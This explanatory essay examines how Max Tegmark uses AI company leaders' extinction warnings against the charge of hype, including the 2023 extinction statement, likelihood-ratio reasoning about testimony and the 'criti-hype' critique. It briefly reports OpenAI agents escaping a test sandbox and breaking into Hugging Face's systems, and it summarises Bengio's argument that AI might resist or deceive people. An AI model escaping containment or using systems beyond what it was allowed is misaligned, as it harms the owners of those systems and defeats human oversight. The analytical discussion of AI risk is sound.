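# Max Tegmark's use of AI company leaders' extinction warnings against the charge of hype

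## What have the heads of AI companies said about human extinction?

Several heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned that the technology they are building could end in disaster for humanity. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their warnings have since become evidence in a dispute over whether the danger is real.

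The hype objection holds that talk of AI causing human extinction is exaggeration or science fiction, not a serious technical concern. In its simplest form, it claims that the people who worry are outsiders and that those who understand the technology don't share their fears. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quoted Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, on this belief. Hendrycks said that even AI researchers commonly think "there only are a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues voice the same fears in private.

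Max Tegmark answers the charge of hype by quoting the heads of AI companies. Tegmark is a physicist and professor at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but Roose noted that few signatures came from the leading labs, which could suggest that AI risk mainly worried outsiders. Two months later, leaders of those labs signed a public statement warning that AI posed a risk of extinction.

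### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had quit Google that month to speak more freely. Roose reported that it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it.

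Hendrycks kept the statement short because people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous disagreed about which dangers mattered and what to do about them, and each added clause would have lost some of them. He told Roose that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. Another reason, according to the center's preamble, is that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list of names would show them how many others shared it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private.

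The sentence is short and gives no probability, date, policy, or account of how AI would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at fifty, since even a one percent chance would justify making the risk a global priority. Signing also did not oblige a chief executive to do anything differently, whereas the March letter had asked for something specific. A signature shows only that the signer was willing to say publicly that extinction from AI is a risk worth serious effort, and to list it alongside nuclear war.

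More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it was released. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the three lab leaders alongside executives from Microsoft and Google, and states that the center verified signatories by email or personal contact. Many signatories did not run AI companies. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Meta's leaders had not signed by the day of release, including Yann LeCun, who led its AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

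When Tegmark cites the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, he is citing a text that both he and the lab leaders signed. A 2024 copy lists him as an MIT professor and also lists Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. It does not date their signatures.

After this, it was harder to dismiss the warnings as coming from outsiders, and critics changed their argument within hours. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of release, Goudarzi (2023) still classed AI systems with malign ends among the "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities". She also observed that the people raising these possibilities were often the ones building the technology, and asked why they kept releasing it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone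 from data theft, energy use and bias. Both critics accepted that insiders were raising the alarm, but challenged their candour.

### What each of them said, and about what

Altman's best-known line predates the statement. On 12 January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an audience member at a venture-capital event in San Francisco asked him for the best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that describing it made you sound crazy. He thought it important to mention the "bad case" too, which was "lights out for all of us". The transcript of StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) and *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* both have this wording. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (Bove, 2023) differs only in having "worst case" for "bad case".

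Bove's article left out what Altman said next, which complicates the line a good deal. In the short term, Altman worried about "an accidental misuse case", in which somebody gets hold of a very powerful system. "It's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil," he said, and he remarked that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when they described what such a system would be like. He then said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety work. So the line is a real warning, and the natural reading of "all of us" is everyone. But Altman attached no probability to it, and the cause of disaster that he could see clearly was human error. Before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he said more mildly that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

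Amodei, the one company head who gives numbers, was warning by July 2023 that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). That October, on Logan Bartlett's podcast, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent, including both people misusing the models and the models themselves going wrong.

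Amodei gave his most quoted figure on 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington. Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his "p(doom)", a half-joking term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined it as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance "that things go really, really badly" at 25 percent. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, he gave the other 75 percent to things going "really, really well".

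Amodei was asked about the destruction of humanity, but his answer covered more than that. TechRadar took "really, really badly" to include threats to the systems a society runs on and badly misused AI, as well as existential risks. This is the magazine's interpretation, not Amodei's, but it fits what he had said in 2023. If extinction counts as one way for things to go really badly, his estimate of extinction could be anywhere from almost zero to 25 percent. His two figures also add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a mixed outcome, so it is hard to read them as more than a way of saying that the danger is large but a good outcome is more likely.

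Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, blurs the distinction by listing Amodei's 25 percent, which is not an extinction estimate, with Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 percent and Hinton's extinction estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The article also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent while backing a colleague's resignation post.

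In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) reported that he thought the world "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up the danger he described as "civilization-level damage", a broader category than extinction. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that he disliked the "doomerism" that he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and he wrote that nothing in the essay was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi faulted him for writing of "autonomy" where he might have written "everyone dies", because the softer word makes it easy for unwilling readers to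 avoid the point. The complaint has some force, and Amodei addressed extinction more directly at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month. When the moderator asked whether humanity would get through this period "without destroying ourselves", he said, "I think this is a risk," and added that people could address it if they worked together.

Hassabis sat beside him at Davos and was the more guarded of the two. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks) arrives, "we would be in uncharted territory", he said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said the labs were all working on AI that improves itself without human involvement, adding that "there are also risks to that kind of system". He did not say there what the risks were. He also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities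 by the end of the decade, which is not an estimate of the risk of disaster. Anyone who cites Hassabis on extinction is relying mostly on his 2023 signature.

### From "lights out" to the Security Council

Altman sounded less alarmed for a while. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he described loss of control as a "theatrical" risk and said it was not his top worry at the time. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, still put solving alignment (getting AI to pursue what people actually want) ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. An interview and an essay are thin evidence for two years of public speaking. The shift was also smaller than it seems, because Altman had already dismissed the idea of an AI that wakes up evil in the same answer where he said "lights out". He came to emphasize the benefits more, but he never withdrew the warning.

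On 23 September 2026, France, which held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council, convened a meeting on AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Amodei both spoke. So did Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had been directly affected by such a risk. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days. The company heads who briefed the Council did not include anyone from Google DeepMind.

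"We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the ambassadors, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In January 2023 he had mostly feared that a person would misuse AI, but now he also feared what AI itself might do. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he warned of systems that might "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Yet the bad outcome he described to the Council was much milder than extinction. He said AI could resemble a new renaissance or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray". He gave as much weight to the danger that one company or country would use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

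Amodei came closer to the language of 2023. He said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and his wording, "I even believe", suggests he knew this might sound extreme. In his next sentence, he said Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A risk to humanity as a whole includes extinction and probably also permanent loss of control, but he did not estimate how likely it was. Both men asked governments for common safety standards and promised to slow down if safety required it. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," Altman said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

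Bengio, who briefed the Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, addressed the hype objection. He said the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks" and acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt. He answered with evidence that did not depend on anyone's sincerity, telling the ambassadors that the agents' behaviour that summer was well documented and that independent experts had validated it.

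Governments heard the same speeches and drew opposite conclusions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to build new global governance around it. President Donald Trump had gone further a day earlier, telling the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. ABC News reported that month that he was still calling fears about AI a "hoax".

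## How does Tegmark use these warnings, and what kind of argument is it?

Tegmark was quoting the lab leaders before the 2023 extinction statement. His essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME on 25 April 2023, compares the public response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists find a comet heading for Earth, but lobbyists, politicians and celebrity gossip defeat their plan to deflect it. The essay goes through the common excuses for inaction one at a time. Late in the essay, under the excuse that the industry has already taken every necessary precaution, Tegmark quotes Altman's "lights out for all of us" and Hassabis's "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", which is a plea for caution and doesn't mention extinction.

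Tegmark used both quotations to argue that the leaders meant well but that good intentions were not enough. He wrote that competition made it hard for them to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure, that "no player can pause alone," and that neither had agreed to the six-month pause.

The essay relies on other arguments to show that the danger exists. One comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Another is an analogy with the West African black rhino. People drove it extinct without hating it, because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns. Tegmark also cited a survey in which, he wrote, half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human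 extinction.

### The Munk Debate and the autumn of 2023

On 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued in Toronto for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. In an interview before the debate, The Hub asked Tegmark which opposing argument he found most credible. He didn't pick one, but said his pessimism came largely from how dismissive society and many researchers had been. He said this was changing, because a "who's who in AI" had now warned of extinction, including Hassabis and Altman as well as academics. He was citing the signatures as evidence that opinion was shifting, and they gave him hope that people would act.

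Tegmark seems not to have mentioned the lab leaders on stage. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, doesn't include them in his speeches, though it could easily have dropped a passing mention. He argued that the damage a technology can do grows with its power, and that superhuman AI could destroy humanity by pursuing the wrong goals, by obeying a malicious owner, or by outcompeting people until they were neither needed nor in control. He also wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, as drug makers must.

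Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against Tegmark's side and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) says support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent, though the final figure was first reported as 61. The voting system broke down during the event, so the organisers asked ticket holders to vote by email, and von Wendt did not know how many replied. The three-point change is therefore weak evidence about who argued better.

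Tegmark used the leaders' warnings more forcefully that October in his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on the 24th. He divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable systems. He equated the last group with superintelligence and wrote that the leading companies openly aim to build it. He added that their executives "have acknowledged" that this could cause mass casualties and even human extinction, citing Altman's "lights out" and the 2023 extinction statement. This resembles using an admission in court. Tegmark recommended that Congress ask the companies to prove their product safe, and if they concede that it could kill everyone, they are badly placed to object.

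The companies could dispute his first step. Tegmark's definition makes superintelligence uncontrollable, but a company that sets out to build it will say it expects to find a way to control it. He also ends his quotation from Altman before the remarks about accidental misuse. A lecture at Gresham College (2023) the next month used the same passage and included those remarks.

Five days after the Senate forum, Tegmark wrote to LeCun on X that he would love to hear "arguments rather than acronyms". In the same post, which DailyAI reproduced, he thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen for realising that snark and corporate lobbying could not refute the arguments of "Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis & Amodei". LeCun replied that the last three were the ones doing the lobbying. The post gives none of the seven people's arguments, so a reader who doesn't already know them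 has only the names to go on. It is also easy to credit such people with positions they haven't taken. DailyAI's article counts Altman and Hassabis among the backers of the March pause letter, although Tegmark had complained in April that neither would agree to the pause.

Amodei's estimate may have been overstated in the same way. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, a machine-made summary of Tegmark's 2023 TED talk, Tegmark quoted Altman again and told the audience that Amodei put the risk of human extinction at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei's range was for civilizational catastrophe in general. The error could be in the summary. If Tegmark made it, he turned a broad estimate into a narrower and more frightening one. Von Wendt made a similar mistake in listing 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to correct this, saying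 that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

### Lisbon and Washington

Tegmark doesn't always cite the lab leaders' warnings when someone calls the danger science fiction. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported that at the Web Summit in November 2024, he answered the view that human-level AI was decades away by pointing to how fast capabilities had grown and how wrong earlier forecasts had been.

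In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tegmark argued for this position at the Web Summit in Lisbon the following month. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an AI-generated account of the talk, emphasizes public opinion, citing his figure that 95 percent of Americans prefer AI tools that solve problems to a superintelligence that could make people obsolete. It treats industry leaders as a secondary point, saying that "even some" of them reject an uncontrollable AI. The statement that lab leaders signed in 2023 gives a ban little support, because it did not specify a remedy.

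By September 2026 Tegmark had an audience in Washington. Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, the far-right media host, had both spoken at a conference Tegmark's institute held there. Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. None of the three runs an AI company. Axios reported that the proposal to ban superintelligence then before the Senate was Sanders's. In an interview for *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Tegmark asked for an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the US agency that approves medicines.

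### What the quotations establish by themselves

One accurate quotation from Altman refutes the claim that only outsiders and science-fiction fans talk about AI killing everyone. It doesn't matter whether Altman was right or sincere, because the claim is about who says such things. Tegmark's quotations are enough to establish this weak conclusion.

The claim that insiders don't really believe in the danger is slightly different and harder to answer. Answering it requires evidence that the warnings are sincere, and the hundreds of researchers who signed the 2023 extinction statement with no company to promote are more useful evidence of that than three chief executives.

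The weak conclusion was useful in the spring of 2023, when few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter. It does little to answer better-informed critics such as Mitchell and LeCun, and quoting more insiders would not have persuaded them. Mitchell told The Hub that people in AI want to believe their work matters, and that some "can believe their own speculations about what might happen too strongly". She accepts that insiders are worried and may be sincere, but still thinks they are wrong. LeCun was an insider himself, who had known Hinton since the 1980s and called Bengio a friend. He told the same interviewer that the idea of a machine suddenly becoming superintelligent was science fiction.

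### The argument from testimony

The strong conclusion is that the danger is real. Reaching it from the leaders' words requires an argument from testimony, in which the claim deserves belief because well-placed people assert it. How much belief it deserves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let "the danger is real" mean that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction, and suppose a listener gives this a probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, before hearing a lab leader's warning. The listener updates by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. If the leader would issue the warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 19, and the probability rises to about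 17 percent.

If leaders would warn almost regardless of the actual danger, because they sincerely share a mistaken belief or because warnings are good for business, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.7. The ratio then falls to 1.14, and the listener ends up at 5.7 percent, barely above the starting point.

| Illustrative case, starting from 5 percent | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Resulting probability |
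|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, whose warnings track the danger | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17% |
| One leader, who would warn almost regardless | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.7% |
| Three leaders of the first kind, treated as independent | 0.8 each | 0.2 each | 77% |
| Three leaders of the second kind, treated as independent | 0.8 each | 0.7 each | 7.3% |

The 77 percent comes from multiplying by 4 three times, which is wrong for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Multiplying is valid only if, given the truth of the matter, one leader's warning makes another's no more likely. But all three signed the same sentence, which the Center for AI Safety had drafted. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and all three belong to a small field in which the same arguments about superintelligence have circulated for years. If the second and third leaders were only repeating what convinced the first, their warnings would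 add no evidence and the figure would stay at 17 percent. The right figure is somewhere between 17 and 77 percent, probably closer to 17.

The argument also has a selection problem, because Tegmark quotes the company heads who warn. Meta's leaders were building large models too, and they had not signed the statement when it came out. A listener who counts Altman's signature as evidence for the danger has to count a refusal to sign as some evidence against it, after allowing for the motives behind the refusal. Leaving refusals out biases the estimate of the danger upwards.

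### Whether motives matter

A common reply to suspicion about the leaders is that their motives don't affect whether their warnings are true. People can say true things for bad reasons, and it is a fallacy to reject a claim because of its source.

For technical arguments this is right. Anyone can examine the premises of Good's argument about machines that design better machines, or of the argument Bengio gave The Hub. Bengio said that staying in existence and controlling one's surroundings are useful steps towards almost any goal, so an AI could come to resist or deceive people without anybody having asked for that. LeCun answered that engineers will choose a machine's drives and will not choose a drive to dominate. One can work through that disagreement without knowing who pays either man. Bengio's argument would be just as good if Altman repeated it purely to sell software.

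"Lights out for all of us", by contrast, has no premises to check. A listener who finds it more believable does so because Altman is in a position to know and presumably means it, and evidence about his motives bears directly on whether he means it. In the example above, learning that a leader would have warned anyway changes 0.2 to 0.7. Anyone who cites the leaders' authority as a reason to believe in the danger can't then dismiss the leaders' motives as irrelevant.

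Tegmark himself treats motives as evidence. In the TIME essay, he suggested that money may be one reason experts dismiss superintelligence. He quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and he noted that most AI researchers get money from big technology companies, directly or indirectly. He preferred the kinder explanation that people are bad at imagining exponential change and things they have never experienced. A critic may likewise treat Altman's financial motives as evidence when judging his warnings.

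Suspicion also has a limit. If critics show that a leader with a commercial motive would warn whether or not the danger was real, the listener returns to the starting estimate of about 5 percent. The probability doesn't fall below that, because the motive isn't evidence against the danger.

### Evidence that does not come from lab leaders

Hinton is the clearest example of someone who gives these warnings with no company to promote. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested in October 2023 that big technology companies were creating the fear of extinction, Hinton cited his own departure from Google as a counterexample. Tegmark's TIME essay also quotes Hinton as saying that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less.

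Bengio also changed his mind, but he told The Hub in 2023 that he did not think GPT-4, then the most advanced model, was dangerous by itself. He was alarmed by how much progress had come from simply using more computing power and data, and by how many people were working on the missing ingredients. He said it could take a few years or decades, "but can we take a chance?" Hinton and Bengio are long-standing colleagues, so their views are not fully independent. But LeCun belongs to the same circle and came to the opposite view, so belonging to it doesn't determine someone's view.

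In April 2023, Tegmark cited a survey that reached beyond famous names, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2022. The group contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17 percent. Of these, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Tegmark said that half of AI researchers give at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction. He left out that extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and that about four in five of the researchers contacted did not reply.

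Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey on a larger scale in late 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six top venues, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Some questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so this survey doesn't isolate extinction either. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave an outcome that bad at least a 10 percent chance. The median answer was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one that mentioned human inability to control AI.

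These numbers support the claim that serious concern is widespread in the field better than the lab leaders' statements do. Few of the respondents had a company to promote, and they were not selected for being alarmed. However, worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and the results shifted by several points when the wording changed, which suggests that many people were not reporting a settled estimate.

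Tegmark's asteroid comparison relies too heavily on such numbers. He invited readers to imagine half of all astronomers giving an asteroid a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Astronomers would get that figure by measuring an orbit, but AI researchers have nothing comparable to measure. Axios observed in September 2026 that inside a lab 10 percent can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". An estimate of that kind is still a reason to take precautions. Tegmark has also stressed how wrong the experts can be. He told The Hub that three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades from mastering language. People who misjudged their own subject that badly may also be overestimating or underestimating the risk of extinction.

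The dissenters gave reasons too. Mitchell argued in 2023 that AI systems had no desires or agency, that a machine couldn't be smarter than people in every respect and yet misunderstand what they wanted, and that society's many layers of institutions would absorb a shock. She had looked into a much-repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to them, and found that a person had prompted the model throughout and done the typing. She was right to correct the story, but her confidence also depended on AI remaining under close human direction, and that assumption has held up poorly. By September 2026 Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps in autonomy".

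LeCun conceded more than Mitchell did. He accepted that machines would eventually surpass people. He doubted that scaling up the large language models of 2023 could ever produce human-level intelligence, but he called them "intrinsically unsafe" if it could. He bet that systems that are easier to control would replace them within five years. His main argument was that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable. Engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from such an environment. They did not come close to killing anyone, and engineers can learn from a failure like that, as LeCun would expect, but his plan relied on the sandbox containing the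 systems while engineers learned.

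## Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Unlike Mitchell and LeCun, who argue about the machines, other critics question the motives of the people giving the warnings. They say a company tells the world that its product could kill everyone because the warning helps to sell the product.

The argument is that a machine able to wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, so anyone who believes the warning also believes that the company has built such a machine, or soon will, and a machine like that is worth buying or investing in. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can end civilization, it "can surely handle some work emails".

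A warning might even persuade better than a boast. Listeners discount a company's praise of its own product, but they tend to give extra weight to a statement against interest, one that harms the speaker if people believe it. A chief executive who says his product might kill everyone seems to be making such a statement. But if the warning brings in money, it doesn't harm him, and listeners are wrong to give it extra weight.

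The warnings work better as a pitch to investors than to customers. Someone who wants help with emails needs software that follows instructions, so a risk of losing control is a defect. The warnings are also mostly about future systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Investors have more reason to be impressed because they are paying for what the company may build later.

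### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel wrote about the idea in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* and later discussed AI on Vice's podcast, in *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

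Criti-hype begins when a company exaggerates what its product can do and a critic accepts the exaggeration but calls the product frightening. The public then hears the company and the critic agree that the product is powerful, though neither has shown that it works as described. For instance, someone who warns that a social network can control its users' minds has accepted the network's pitch to advertisers.

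Tegmark is an outside critic who repeats what lab leaders say about their own technology, so he would be a clear example of criti-hype if their claims are inflated. But calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the claims are inflated, which is the point in dispute, and gives no evidence for it.

Seymour argues that a large language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He may be right about what counts as a goal, but a system can affect the world without having goals in his sense, as a thermostat does when it heats a house. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had such goals, and the question for safety is what systems like them will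 do.

### Lying, or believing it and profiting

The charge that AI warnings are marketing predates the 2023 extinction statement. The Los Angeles Times (2023) recalled that its columnist Brian Merchant had argued that March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for a man like Altman. When the statement came out, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the warnings a bluff, but then told the magazine that most of the signatories "mean well".

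Rushkoff's two remarks are compatible, because the charge of hype can mean two things. It can mean that the leaders don't believe their warnings, in which case the warnings are lies and Tegmark can't use them as testimony. Or it can mean that the leaders believe their warnings and also profit from them, just as a doctor who owns shares in a vaccine maker may honestly recommend the vaccine.

Critics in autumn 2026 mostly made the milder charge. Serazio wrote that a warning can be both "alarmist and advertising", and that worrying in public is part of the sales effort, "intentional or not". Seymour didn't doubt the good faith of the Anthropic researchers who raised the alarm, but he thought their warnings still promoted AI, because a technology that could destroy everyone seems to deserve enormous investment.

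The science writer Philip Ball made a more damaging suggestion in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the industry had promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and had done it so well that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". If the leaders came to their belief this way, their sincerity is little evidence of danger, because they would be warning almost regardless of the danger, like the second kind of leader in the earlier numerical example. Ball's explanation fits company founders best. It fits Bengio less well, and it does not easily explain the many surveyed researchers who had no company to glorify.

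### The distraction charge

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, wrote that whatever the leaders believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She found it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk were calling for a slowdown in September 2026, just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

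The charge holds only if a newspaper or a legislature that takes up extinction drops something else. That is plausible for a front page on a given day but less clear over longer periods. Lennard's own examples count somewhat against it, since the opposition to data centers grew during more than three years of extinction warnings from the lab leaders. Hendrycks had already answered the charge in 2023, saying in a remark that Popular Science quoted that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Even if the charge is correct, it is a complaint about priorities and doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

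### The September 2026 resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views.

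Coxon expected the charge of hype. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If the warnings were a sales pitch, these people should express more fear in public than in private, and Coxon described the reverse. He is one witness, but he was criticising his former employers and had little reason to flatter them.

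Hubinger backed him within hours, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, but Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction.

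Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation Axios put at up to $2 trillion. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The tech critic Paris Marx wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI "generate press and impress potential investors".

The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but the content of the posts is hard to explain as marketing. Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness, and Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, admitted that the company did not know how to solve its most important safety problem. Anthropic could have advertised its power without admitting that. Lennard also noted that AI stocks had fallen during those days. A successful stock promotion would be expected to raise prices, but share prices move for many reasons, so the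 fall proves little.

### Warnings from before the companies

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the theory that the leaders invented the danger to sell AI is plainly false. If it were true, they should have begun warning about the danger once they had AI to sell. Part of his case is that they began much earlier and gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The early record supports him better on Altman than on Amodei.

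In October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part in a discussion with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff worried about superintelligence before almost anyone else. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Amodei plainly took the subject seriously, but he spent much of the conversation disputing the gloomier claims of the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

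Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei thought an AI with such a crude goal would be "very strangely written". He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might fail first because they misunderstood the world, "and so we aren't threatened in the first place". According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements, Amodei also expected that people could examine the inside of a question-answering AI without too much difficulty, and that it would be relatively easy to rally people behind safety.

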